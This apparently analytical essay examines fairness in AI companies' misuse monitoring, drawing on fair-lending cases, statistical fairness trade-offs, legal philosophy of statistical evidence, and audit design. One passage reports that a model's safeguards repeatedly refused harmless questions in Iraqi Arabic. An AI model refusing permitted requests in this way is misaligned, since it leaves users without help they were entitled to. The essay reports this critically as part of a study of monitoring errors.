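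Blattner and Nelson estimate that making credit scores equally reliable for minority and majority applicants could cut the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would correct refusals that were bad decisions even for the lender. These refusals also perpetuate the problem, because people who are denied loans don't get to show that they would repay them.

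New AI accounts also have thin files. If a company wrongly closes an account in its first week, the user never builds up the history of ordinary use that would distinguish them from a scammer with an equally new account.

A lender can refuse two groups at the same rate and still judge one less accurately. Suppose each group has 900 reliable payers and 100 defaulters, and the lender refuses 100 people from each. In the first group, it refuses 60 defaulters and 40 reliable payers. In the second, whose credit files contain less information, it refuses 40 defaulters and 60 reliable payers. The refusal rate is 10% in both groups, but a reliable payer in the second is 50% more likely to be refused. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, argue that fair-lending practice has focused too narrowly on equal approval rates and interest rates, and has neglected how accurately models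 judge different groups.

### Judged by their classmates

The online lender Upstart used the school an applicant had attended as a feature in its model, according to a review by Senator Warren's office. This can mean judging applicants partly by how other people from the same school have repaid. In 2020, the advocacy groups NAACP Legal Defense Fund and Student Borrower Protection Center told Upstart that using educational data could harm communities of color. Upstart and the groups agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model as an independent monitor.

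Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart, published four reports between 2021 and 2024. Its findings resembled those of the Federal Reserve. The firm found no quantitative evidence that any feature was a close proxy for a protected group, but Upstart's model disadvantaged Black applicants in approvals (Relman Colfax, 2024). It also identified another model that would probably have met Upstart's needs with smaller disparities. The firm did not say whether Upstart complied with discrimination law, because that was outside its task as monitor.

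The National Law Review reports a more explicit use of classmates' conduct alleged in Massachusetts, where state regulators accused a student loan company of scoring applicants partly by the default rate at their college. This allegedly led to worse results for some racial groups, and the regulators said the company had never tested its models for such disparities. The company settled. Under such a system, two graduates with identical finances could get different scores because other borrowers from their colleges had defaulted at different rates.

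### How to search for a less discriminatory model

Lenders can often build several models that predict repayment about equally well but would lead them to refuse different people. This helps in the search for a less discriminatory alternative, which matters in the last step of the disparate-impact test.

The lender first trains many versions of its model. It might leave out a feature, change how much weight a feature can have, or penalize the model during training for gaps between groups. It then tests each version on applicants whose records it did not use in training, and measures both how well the version predicts and how large the gap between groups is. It discards the versions that predict too poorly and chooses the one with the smallest gap from those that remain. This invented example has four candidates:

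| Model | Approved loans that default | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 5.0% | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Alternative 1 | 5.0% | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| Alternative 2 | 5.1% | 49% | 36% | 13 points |
| Alternative 3 | 6.5% | 49% | 43% | 6 points |

A lender that insists on matching its current default rate will choose the first alternative and reduce the gap by two points. If it accepts a default rate 0.1 points higher, it can choose the second and reduce the gap by seven points.

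Upstart and its monitor never resolved their disagreement about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center, Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected the monitor's alternative model, claiming that it would reduce accuracy unacceptably. Upstart said its own alternative could substantially reduce the disparities, but the monitor did not validate this.

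American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* quotes the monitor, Relman Colfax, objecting to the rejection of every alternative model whose measured performance doesn't exactly match the current model's. Relman Colfax recommended accounting for the uncertainty in any estimate of a model's future performance.

The invented example supports both sides. If each default rate came from 4,000 loans, chance could easily move it by up to 0.7 points either way, so the difference between 5.0% and 5.1% would mean very little. Testing both models on the same applicants would reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it. But a loss too small for a test to detect can still be real. Over a million loans, an extra 0.1 points would mean 1,000 more defaults.

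### Where the search can go wrong

A lender that compares many models can mistake chance for improvement. Suppose it tests 200 alternatives that all have a true gap of 20 points. If only 500 of the test applicants are Black, chance might typically shift each measured gap by about two points, so the best of the 200 could appear to have a gap of only 14 or 15 points. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because models tested on the same applicants tend to make similar errors, but the lender should still check its chosen model on new applicants.

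The lender also lacks repayment records for many of the people an alternative model would newly approve. The second alternative in the table would approve more Black applicants than the current model does, including some the lender has always refused. The 5.1% estimate for that alternative therefore depends partly on guesses about how they would have repaid.

A good result can also become outdated quickly. Relman Colfax explains that Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished analyzing the previous version for the third report. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same search to its newer models rather than adopt the alternative the monitor had found.

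The choice of fairness measure can even reverse which group credit scores appear to favor. *Credit Access in the United States* (Hendren, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) linked credit, census and tax records for more than 25 million Americans. Among people with the same credit score, Black borrowers fell behind on payments more often than white borrowers, so by this test the scores understated the difference in risk. But among people who went on to repay, Black borrowers had received lower scores. Both can be true because scores capture only part of a real difference in repayment rates. Anyone seeking a fairer model would have to decide which gap to reduce.

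Searching for a better model cannot give a lender information it does not have. If Blattner and Nelson are right that thin credit files cause much of the problem, a lender may gain more from learning about an applicant's rent payments than from training more models.

Lenders have received little official guidance on searching for less discriminatory algorithms. In 2024, Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America asked the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to state in writing that it expected a thorough search, and to explain which techniques and fairness measures to use. Their *Statement on Obligation to Search for and Implement Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) notes that the bureau's staff had until then stated this expectation only orally. In July 2026, the bureau removed disparate impact from its credit rules, which took away much of the federal pressure to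 search.

### What an AI company could borrow from lenders

The simplest lesson from Ramirez's case is that a company should check the other facts it already has before acting on a match. If two accounts share an internet address, those facts include their devices, payment cards and conversations.

An AI company could also train several versions of its monitor and look for one that catches about as much misuse with smaller gaps between groups. But it would have trouble measuring both the misuse caught and the gaps, because its records of misuse come largely from its own monitor and reviewers. Lenders eventually learn whether the people they approved repaid, while an AI company seldom learns whether someone it banned was innocent and may never discover misuse on the accounts it left open.

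Selective investigation also weakens the proxy test. The Federal Reserve could compare credit features with missed payments, which lenders record regardless of the borrower's race. But if an AI company has mostly investigated people who write in Vietnamese, its records will link the language to misuse even among users of the same nationality. The language will then pass the test even if people who write in it are no more likely to misuse the system.

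American lenders must also give reasons when they refuse credit. Johnson could challenge American Express publicly only because the company told him about the other shoppers in its letter. This duty does not guarantee useful explanations, since the Massachusetts regulators also accused the student loan company of giving inaccurate reasons. But a user who is told only of an unspecified policy violation has much less information for challenging the decision.

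Federal law generally prevents lenders from asking about an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages, but lenders can still estimate it from names and addresses to test their models. An AI company may have only an email address for many users, and an estimate based on American surnames and neighborhoods would not help much with users in Kenya or Brazil.

People trying to evade a misuse monitor also adapt much faster than most borrowers can. Few people can fake ten years of loan payments, but a reseller can run 20,000 accounts and change whatever seems to get them banned. Suppose a company stops treating shared payment cards as a warning sign because doing so burdens large families, and because its monitor works equally well on last year's data without that signal. Scammers who had been paying for a separate card for each account could then go back to using one. The company would have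 to keep testing the new monitor after launch, since last year's data could not show how scammers would respond to the change.

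## Which errors are acceptable, and who should bear them?

Even a company with the best monitor it can build has to decide how many innocent people it may penalize to stop one misuser. The acceptable number depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and whether the same people are harmed repeatedly.

### How sure should a company be?

Suppose a company thinks there is a probability p that an account is misusing its service. Let W be the harm a penalty does if the user is innocent, and H the harm it prevents if the user is guilty. On average, the penalty prevents p × H of harm and causes (1 − p) × W, so it does more good than harm if:

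p > W ÷ (W + H)

If W and H are equal, the company should act only when misuse is more likely than not. If H is 999 times W, it should act whenever the probability of misuse is above 0.1%. Because 0.1% is also the base rate in the invented population of a million accounts, even the slightest sign of misuse would justify a penalty.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) gives a medical example of acting on weak evidence. A mother found a live bat in her house, and the pediatrician recommended rabies shots for her baby. The bat had probably not bitten the baby, and few bats have rabies, but the disease is fatal without prompt treatment. Criminal courts instead treat acting wrongly as worse than failing to act. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times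 as bad as a wrongful acquittal, convicting someone is justified only when the probability of guilt is at least about 91%.

In the translator's office, one of 31 accounts belongs to a scammer. If the company knows only the address, each account has a 3.2% chance of being the scammer's. Suspending all 31 would be worthwhile only if stopping the scammer prevented more than 30 times the harm of one wrongful suspension. Stopping a spammer is unlikely to prevent that much harm, but stopping someone who is planning a massacre probably would.

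H includes only the harm that the penalty prevents, not all the harm the user might do, so a company can easily overestimate it. If a scammer will open a new account tomorrow, a ban prevents only a day's worth of scams. The evidence also has to point to the harm being counted. Scam emails are hardly evidence that anyone in the office is building a biological weapon, so the company can't use the danger of such weapons to justify suspending the tenants.

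The company may also underestimate W, because users bear most of it. Suppose a wrongful ban costs a freelancer $500 in lost work but costs the company only a $20 subscription, while a correct ban prevents $1,000 of fraud. If the company counts the freelancer's loss, it should be at least 33% sure before it bans her. If it counts only its own, 2% is enough. A company could also be too lenient if it overlooks the losses of scam victims, who are usually strangers to it. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of the decision-maker, such as profit. He wants researchers to instead study how automated decisions distribute welfare.

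### Dividing the same errors differently

The formula's result also doesn't depend on who is harmed. In the invented population, the monitor wrongly flags 4,995 people. Suppose a minority holds 10% of the accounts and misuses the service at the same rate as everyone else. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of misusers in both groups, but flags innocent members of the minority at a much higher rate than other innocent users.

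| | Minority | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Misusers flagged | 90 | 810 |
| Innocent people flagged | 3,197 | 1,798 |
| False positive rate | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Precision | 3% | 31% |

The minority has a tenth of the accounts but receives 64% of the wrongful flags. If the monitor spread its errors evenly, the minority would receive about 500 instead of 3,197. The total harm would be the same, so the formula gives the company no reason to prefer the even spread.

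This case is straightforward because the minority fares worse on all the usual measures of fairness. Its innocent members are more likely to be flagged, and a flag against one of its members is much less reliable.

Applying the cost rule to each group separately also exposes the problem. Suppose H is nine times W, so that the company needs a probability of misuse above 10% to penalize an account. If only 3% of the flagged accounts in the minority belong to misusers, penalizing them fails the company's own standard and does more harm than good. The monitor's overall precision hides this because, at 15%, it is above the threshold.

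### Why fairness measures conflict when groups differ

The measures stop agreeing if the groups really do misuse the service at different rates. Suppose the base rate is 0.1% in one group and 0.5% in another. The company wants a flag to mean the same thing in both, so it keeps precision at 30% and catches 90% of misusers in each. For every 100,000 accounts, the results are:

| | Base rate of 0.1% | Base rate of 0.5% |
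|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 100 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 450 |
| Wrong flags | 210 | 1,050 |
| Innocent accounts | 99,900 | 99,500 |
| False positive rate | 0.21% | 1.06% |

Innocent people in the second group are five times as likely to be flagged. At 30% precision, every three correct flags come with seven wrong ones, so a group with more misusers must also have more wrong flags. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship, where b is the base rate:

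false positive rate = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × share of misusers caught

If two groups have different base rates of misuse, a monitor with the same precision and detection rate for both will have different false positive rates, unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

Chouldechova used this result to explain a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that its high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups. Both findings could be true because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

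Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for monitors that give each account a probability instead of a yes or no. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration: of the accounts in each group that receive a score of 20%, for example, 20% really are misusers.
- Balance for the innocent: innocent people have the same average score in each group.
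- Balance for the guilty: misusers have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the software with human reviewers would not avoid the conflict.

The conflict matters even though misuse is very rare on an AI platform. The two false positive rates in the table differ by less than one percentage point, but that difference means 840 more innocent people are flagged for every 100,000 accounts.

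The company could decide to equalize the false positive rates instead. If it lowered the second group's rate to 0.21% and still caught 90% of misusers, precision there would rise to about 68%, compared with 30% in the first group. But it would need better information to do this. Without it, the company could reduce wrong flags in the second group only by letting more misusers through, some of whom might be scammers targeting people who speak their language. It could also raise the first group's rate to 1.06%, but that would add more than 800 wrong flags there and help nobody in the second group. The statistician Sharad Goel warns in the abstract of *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

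Extra review would be a better way to close the gap. If reviewers cleared four out of five of the 1,050 wrongly flagged people in the second group and kept all the correct flags, 210 wrong flags would remain and the false positive rates would be equal. Precision would still differ, but the improvement would take reviewers' time without causing more users to lose their accounts. Hellman also considers greater accuracy the most promising remedy.

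### Is a higher false positive rate unfair?

The simplest argument for equal false positive rates is that people who are equal in the features that justify a burden should have the same chance of bearing it, as Loi and colleagues argue. Misuse justifies a ban, and innocent people in every group are alike in having done nothing wrong. By this standard, the fivefold gap is unfair even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

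Hellman makes a more cautious argument. She thinks precision is relevant to what a company should believe about a flagged account, while error rates are more relevant to how it should treat people. She compares groups by the ratio of the false positive rate to the share of misusers missed. A higher ratio in one group suggests that the company cares less about mistakes against that group's innocent members. She considers this a warning sign, not proof, because different base rates can produce the gap even if the company requires the same evidence against everyone.

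Her ratio can fail to reveal the problem that matters most to innocent users. Suppose a monitor flags 0.2% of innocent people and misses 10% of misusers in one group, but flags 1% and misses 50% in another. The ratio is the same in both groups, but innocent people in the second are five times as likely to be flagged. They are also less well protected if the misusers in their group target other members of the group.

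Hellman's practical advice is easier to accept. A gap gives a company reason to check whether its data is biased and whether it is "compounding injustice", her term for using the results of past unfairness to justify treating people worse now. Her example is a parole board that counts childhood abuse against a prisoner because victims of abuse reoffend more often. Even if the statistics are correct, the prisoner suffers twice for what someone else did. An AI company might do something similar by counting a user's region against them when fraud is common there because war has destroyed most of the honest work.

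Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness does not require equal error rates. He imagines giving people coins at random, each labeled with its exact chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigning each person to one of two rooms. A program predicts heads for everyone whose coin is labeled above 50%.

In room A, twelve people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten people have 60% coins and ten have 40% coins. If the coins land heads at their labeled rates, ten people in each room get heads. The program wrongly predicts heads for three of the ten people who get tails in room A, and for four of the ten in room B. Its predictions of heads are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% of the time in room B.

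Hedden considers the program perfectly fair despite these gaps, because it used the best possible information and did not take the rooms into account. Of the eleven statistical measures he examines, he finds that only calibration could be a requirement of fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against measuring fairness by equal false positive rates.

Hedden accepts that a gap can be evidence of unfairness, and that rooms are very different from races or genders. According to a reply to his paper, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, his argument doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today.

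In the coin game, nobody can predict a toss better than its label does, so the extra mistakes in room B were unavoidable. Misuse monitors are different because the translator either has run a scam or has not, and the company could often find out by reading her conversations. If the company makes more mistakes about one group, the reason may be that it gathered worse information about that group.

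Calibration does not prevent this. If the company gave all 31 tenants in her office a score of 3.2%, the score would be perfectly calibrated, because one in 31 is a scammer. It would still be a poor reason to ban anyone when the company could tell the tenants apart.

Equal false positive rates are therefore more useful as a check than as a requirement. If two groups behave alike, a large gap in their rates is very hard to defend. If the company believes they behave differently, it should have evidence besides its own past flags, and it should be able to explain why it couldn't easily have cleared more innocent people in the group with the higher rate.

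### Must the evidence be about the person?

Many people would object to banning the translator because of her address even if every group suffered such errors equally. They would say the company should judge her on evidence about herself. Philosophers of law have tried for decades to explain what it means to judge someone this way.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines a woman injured in an accident caused by a taxi whose color she could not see. Six of every ten taxis in town that night belonged to the Red Cab company, so the taxi was probably red. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than false, but most people feel uneasy about making Red Cab pay on this evidence. They would feel much less uneasy if a witness had seen a red taxi, even though witnesses are often wrong.

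Thomson suggests that the difference is causal. If the taxi was red, its color would explain why it looked red to the witness, but the accident doesn't explain how many taxis Red Cab owns. Without such a causal connection, a court that correctly blamed Red Cab would just have been lucky. Statistics can have such a connection too. If the racial makeup of an employer's staff differs greatly from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

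*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a different test, called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not hold it if it were false. If someone believes her lottery ticket lost because she read it in a newspaper, her belief is sensitive, because the newspaper would probably have printed her number if she had won. If she believes it only because the odds were terrible, her belief is not sensitive, because she would have believed it even if she had won.

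Under either test, a ban based only on the translator's address looks bad. Her neighbor's scams explain why the address is suspicious, but none of the evidence comes from anything she did. The company would suspect her just as much whether she was running scams or not.

The two tests give a different result for a banned user who returns, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did with a second account. Suppose a new account appears on the same phone as a banned one. The same person opening both would explain the match, whereas a stranger would probably have used a different phone. The match is therefore evidence about the person, even if the new account contains only requests for recipes. A rule that let the company consider only what someone typed into the current account would exclude this evidence.

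The same kind of match can be much weaker evidence on a shared device. If the banned user had used a computer in a public library, the next person to use it would match too. A company therefore can't permanently classify each signal as individual or statistical. It has to ask what else could explain a particular match.

Neither test is entirely secure. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) offers counterexamples to both. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) notes that courts accept purely statistical evidence in some lawsuits over harmful substances. A general ban on such evidence would therefore go further than the law does.

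Enoch and colleagues themselves deny that courts should value knowledge above accuracy. They ask readers to choose for their children between a legal system that convicts only on evidence philosophers would approve of and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. An AI company could make the same argument for a monitor that uses resemblance and makes fewer mistakes overall.

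Their own objection to statistical evidence is about incentives. Suppose 98% of the people at a stadium got in without paying, and a court would therefore convict anyone who was there. A man deciding whether to buy a ticket knows the court will convict him either way, so the law gives him no reason to pay. *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law* argues that their discussion of incentives contains important mistakes, and that incentives sometimes favor relying on statistics.

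The argument applies fairly well to similarity-based enforcement. If a company suspends everyone at a scammer's address, the other tenants can't keep their accounts by behaving well. They could watch each other for signs of fraud, but few people would want to work in an office like that. A penalty for returning after a ban doesn't have this problem, because a banned user can avoid it by staying away.

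The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen offers a more practical standard. He argues that judging people statistically is not wrong in itself, and that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information reasonably available. A company fails this standard if it bans the translator because of her address without considering the conversations, device and payment details it has. It meets the standard if it finds the banned user's phone behind a new account and checks for signs that the phone has changed hands before acting, even if it turns out to be wrong.

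### What a lighter penalty changes

The cost rule compares a penalty with doing nothing, but a company usually has other options. Suppose that misuse does 100 units of harm if nobody intervenes. A ban prevents all of it but costs an innocent user 20 units. A temporary check prevents 60 units and costs an innocent user half a unit in delays. The best choice then depends on the probability of misuse:

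| Probability of misuse | Option with the least expected harm |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8% | Do nothing |
| 0.8% to 33% | Temporary check |
| Above 33% | Ban |

If the company could only ban the account or ignore it, a ban would be worthwhile above 17%. Having a lighter option nearly doubles the evidence a ban requires. The tenants in the translator's office, at 3.2%, would get the temporary check.

OpenAI lifts its temporary account-level checks without an appeal once the user's recent activity becomes less concerning. This protects people who would never have complained, whereas a mistaken ban lasts until somebody notices it. Users who don't want to wait may be able to retry the request on a faster but less capable model. This is a milder burden than having the company switch models for them, because they choose the weaker model themselves.

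For some people, though, a temporary check may never end. A professional security tester, for example, could keep extending it just by doing her job. She can report a bad response with the thumbs-down button, but OpenAI says this does not immediately lift the checks.

OpenAI's cybersecurity suspensions for developers also expire, after seven days. OpenAI admits that it is still calibrating these safeguards and that they may occasionally flag legitimate research. Losing access for a week is a serious setback for a startup with a deadline, but a mistaken suspension ends even if OpenAI never discovers the error.

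### Who can prove they are trustworthy?

A company can also let people show that they are legitimate before it penalizes them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why this is useful in security work. A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a developer trying to fix a program or an attacker trying to break into it. If the wording doesn't show which, the identity of the person asking may help.

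By late 2026, the program had two main levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI refuses fewer requests from approved users, and Red covers more models and more advanced work than Blue. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but only businesses and other organizations can apply for Red. Blue does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, so a freelance tester would normally face the standard safeguards on that model however good her record was.

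OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion makes sense if the company wants to help defenders as much as possible, but it favors large security firms over a volunteer who maintains a small charity's website and may be just as innocent. Approved applicants still face some safeguards.

Trusted access also does little for people who are penalized for resembling flagged accounts. The translator's profession would not explain her neighbor's scams, and a program for security experts would not admit her.

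Far more people can use an identity check. It may show that someone is not a returning banned user, but it doesn't rule out scamming, because a scammer can also have a valid passport.

Anthropic's identity check normally takes less than five minutes. Users need an ID, which can come from "most countries", and a phone or computer with a camera, according to the instructions preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). Anthropic rejects photocopies, student cards, digital IDs and temporary paper IDs. People who fail the check can try again several times and then contact the company.

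These rules make forgery harder, but they exclude some honest people:

- A refugee may have only a temporary paper document.
- Someone who has just lost a wallet may have a digital license and a photocopy of a passport.
- A citizen of a country outside the accepted group may have a perfectly valid passport that doesn't count.
- A dissident may have every document but be afraid to connect a real name to conversations about the government.

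An identity check can therefore concentrate the harm further. Suppose the company in the earlier example asks everyone it flags for ID. If 20% of the wrongly flagged people in the minority can't provide it, compared with 2% of the others, about 640 innocent people in the minority and 36 others will lose their accounts. The minority makes up 64% of the people wrongly flagged but about 95% of those who suffer lasting exclusion.

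The company could reduce this by accepting other evidence, such as a video call, a long-standing payment card or a letter from an employer, but scammers could try to fake these too. A reasonable compromise would be to require ID only for the most dangerous capabilities and let people who cannot provide it keep a limited account.

### Should companies compensate people they wrongly ban?

Some wrongful penalties will remain even if a company does all this. The people who receive them are harmed by a system that protects everyone else, which is a good reason to compensate them.

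Hedden makes a similar suggestion about charging people to drive into a city at rush hour, which may reduce congestion but take a larger share of poor drivers' income. He would keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. An AI company could likewise keep a useful signal and make up for the burden it creates. For example, if a signal causes many mistakes among Vietnamese speakers, the company could pay for more reviewers who read Vietnamese.

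Compensating individuals is more direct, though no AI company appears to have published a general scheme for it. At a minimum, a company that reverses a ban could restore the user's conversations, refund them for the time lost and explain what went wrong. It could also make a fixed payment, as the Dutch government is doing for students whom it checked and cleared. If Anthropic had paid $50 for each of the 42,000 bans it reversed in early 2026, it would have spent $2.1 million.

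Compensation would also make the company's calculation more accurate. In the freelancer's case, the company needed to be only 2% sure because it ignored $480 of the $500 in harm. If it had to repay her full loss, it would choose the 33% threshold out of self-interest.

Paying users whose appeals succeed creates two serious problems. Scammers would have another reason to appeal, especially if the payment was in cash and they ran thousands of accounts. Refunds and service credits would attract fewer of them. The company would also save money every time it rejected a valid appeal, so someone outside the company should be able to review rejections.

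Even a generous compensation scheme would miss people who never appeal or don't know the company penalized them. It also couldn't undo a missed deadline or bring back a lost client. A company should read a few conversations if that would prevent a mistake, because the user would almost certainly rather keep the account than receive $50 after losing it.

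## How can the fairness of a misuse monitor be audited?

Appeals miss wrongly penalized users who never complain, so a company that wants to know how often its monitor is wrong has to recheck a random sample of accounts. It then has to compare error rates across groups, check whether chance could explain any difference, and find out which signals cause the difference. No AI company appears to have published an audit like this.

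### Rechecking accounts without knowing the verdict

The company draws one random sample from the accounts it penalized and another from those it did not. It mixes the two and gives them to reviewers without the monitor's scores or decisions, because a reviewer who knows about a ban may look for reasons to agree with it.

Some reviewers should also work without seeing which addresses, cards and devices an account shares with flagged ones. For example, two reviewers could check each of 1,000 penalized accounts, one seeing only what the account's owner did and the other also seeing these links.

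| Reviewer who sees only the account | Reviewer who also sees its links | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Misuse | 600 |
| Innocent | Misuse | 250 |
| Innocent | Innocent | 150 |

Neither reviewer supports the last 150 penalties. The 250 in the middle row depend entirely on links. Some of those accounts may belong to a coordinated network whose members look harmless individually, like the ones that asked Claude for search-engine keywords, and others may belong to people like the translator. Until investigators examine those 250 more closely, the company can say only that between 15% and 40% of all the penalties in the table were wrong.

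The company can also measure how easily links sway its reviewers. It could copy a few accounts that it has good reason to think innocent and add linkage evidence from someone else's case to the copies. If reviewers find many of these guilty, the company should trust their verdicts on the 250 less.

Reviewers need to understand the language the conversations are in. An AI model could do a first reading cheaply, but a model that shares the monitor's weaknesses would repeat its mistakes. Claude Fable 5's safeguards refused the same harmless questions in Iraqi Arabic three times in a row, so using those safeguards to check the refusals would have upheld them.

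The company can estimate how much misuse the monitor misses by checking accounts it left alone, but a simple random sample will contain very few misusers. In the invented population of a million accounts, the monitor missed 100 misusers among 994,105 unflagged accounts, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about one. The company can find more by checking a larger share of the accounts that scored just below the threshold. If 20,000 such accounts contain 80 of the missed misusers, a sample of 5,000 should contain about 20, and multiplying that count by four gives an estimate for the whole group.

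The remaining 974,105 accounts are harder to audit. If reviewers check 5,000 of them and find no misuse, the whole group could still contain up to about 580 misusers. The company would also have read the conversations of thousands of innocent people, so it should remove names first and limit each reading to a short period.

### What would a banned user have done?

Reviewers can judge only what happened before the penalty. If a company bans someone on her second day, reviewers may have three conversations to read, and they can't see how she would have used the account afterward. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Lenders have the same problem when they reject applicants, since they can't see whether those applicants would have repaid their loans.

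A company can fill part of the gap by randomizing some bans. Suppose it bans every account with a suspicion score above 80 out of 100. Among accounts that score between 80 and 85, it could instead ban a random half and put a temporary check on each answer for the other half, then watch the checked accounts for 60 days. If 120 of 1,000 checked accounts misuse the service, about 12% of the accounts in that band belong to active misusers, with a margin of error of two percentage points. In the earlier example, a ban did more good than a temporary check only when the probability of misuse was above 33%. By that standard, the company should stop banning accounts in this band.

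The lottery can only help the innocent users in it, because everyone in it would otherwise have lost their account. But the people a misuser defrauds during the 60 days did not agree to take part. The 12% may also be too low, because misusers who notice the checks may behave well for a while or move to another account. The lottery also provides no evidence about accounts that score 95.

A company should not use the lottery to leave an account open when it suspects the owner of planning violence, seeking a biological or chemical weapon, sexually abusing children or attacking a hospital's computers. A single missed case could do more harm than all the wrongful bans in the experiment. The lottery suits spam, fake reviews, unauthorized resale and perhaps small frauds, provided the company limits how much each account can do. For graver risks, the company would have to keep the penalty and give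 investigators more evidence, for example by asking the user for an explanation.

### Comparing groups without recording everyone's ethnicity

A company can start with groups already visible in its records. It usually knows the language of the prompts, the country a connection appears to come from, and whether the IP address belongs to a home, an office, a VPN or thousands of mobile customers. These features can reveal many cases where the monitor misunderstands what users write or links them to flagged accounts because they share an address. They reveal much less about ethnicity, since a Kurdish speaker in Berlin may well write to a chatbot in German.

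Voluntary surveys can supply the missing data on users' traits, preferably with an outside research organization holding the answers. A survey sent after the monitor has flagged people can understate the false positive rate. If the actual rate in a minority is 0.4%, but wrongly flagged people are half as likely as others to answer, the survey will show a rate of about 0.2%. Recruiting a panel of new users and following them avoids this problem, though dissidents and others with reason to fear such questions may still refuse.

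American lenders and regulators often estimate race instead, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with data on neighborhoods. Suppose a woman has a surname whose bearers are half Black and half white, and she lives in a neighborhood that is home to five of every 100,000 Black Americans and one of every 100,000 white Americans. The estimated probability that she is Black is (0.5 × 5) ÷ (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1), or 83%.

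BISG works badly for people whose names or neighborhoods are unusual for their group, such as a Black family with a common surname in a mostly white suburb. Even correct probabilities can distort a comparison. Suppose half of a company's users each have an 83% chance of being Black and the other half each have a 17% chance, and the true false positive rates are 0.4% for Black users and 0.2% for white users. If the auditor counts each person as partly Black and partly white according to these probabilities, the estimated rates are about 0.34% and 0.26%, which hides more than half of the gap. BISG can also lead an auditor to overstate a gap. If wrong flags are common for everyone living in crowded, mostly Black neighborhoods, the auditor will attribute some of the effect of crowding to race.

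A third party can match the company's records to sensitive data, as the Dutch statistics office did for the DUO audit. Cryptography can remove the need for a trusted third party. It lets a company that knows which accounts it penalized and a survey organization that knows people's ethnicity jointly calculate totals for each group without seeing each other's records. Because wrong flags are rare, these totals can be small enough for privacy rules to distort them badly. If the true counts were 23 in one group and 47 in another, rounding to the nearest ten, as the Dutch office did, would increase the ratio between them from about 2 to 2.5.

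*Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (Liu, Do and colleagues, 2023) measures group fairness without using group labels. For each person, the method averages the outcomes of everyone in a social network, giving more weight to people closely connected to that person. It then measures how unequal these averages are, in one version by dividing their variance by twice the square of the overall mean.

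Suppose two groups of equal size have false positive rates of 0.2% and 0.4%. If all the weight stays within each group, the measure is 0.056, the same as in an ordinary comparison with known groups. If 20% of the weight crosses between them, the averages become 0.24% and 0.36%, and the measure falls to 0.02. The method still detects a gap, but it understates the gap and doesn't identify which group is worse off.

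As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the method works only if homophily reflects the groups that matter. An AI company's network links accounts that share cards or addresses, which may have little to do with ethnicity. If the monitor also treats accounts as more suspicious when they are linked to flagged ones, wrong flags will cluster in the network even if every ethnic group suffers them equally. The method would detect inequality if thirty tenants in the translator's office were suspended, whatever their backgrounds. It would therefore be more useful for finding concentrated harm than for proving discrimination.

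### How many accounts does a comparison need?

Suppose the company wants to tell a false positive rate of 0.2% in one group from a rate of 0.4% in another. The number of innocent accounts it needs in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.002 and 0.004. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if the rates were equal, the audit would wrongly report a gap one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the audit would detect a real gap of this size four times in five.

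The first part of the formula comes to about 7.85. The part in square brackets is 0.001996 + 0.003984 = 0.00598, and dividing that by 0.002² gives 1,495. Multiplying 7.85 by 1,495 gives about 11,700 innocent accounts per group.

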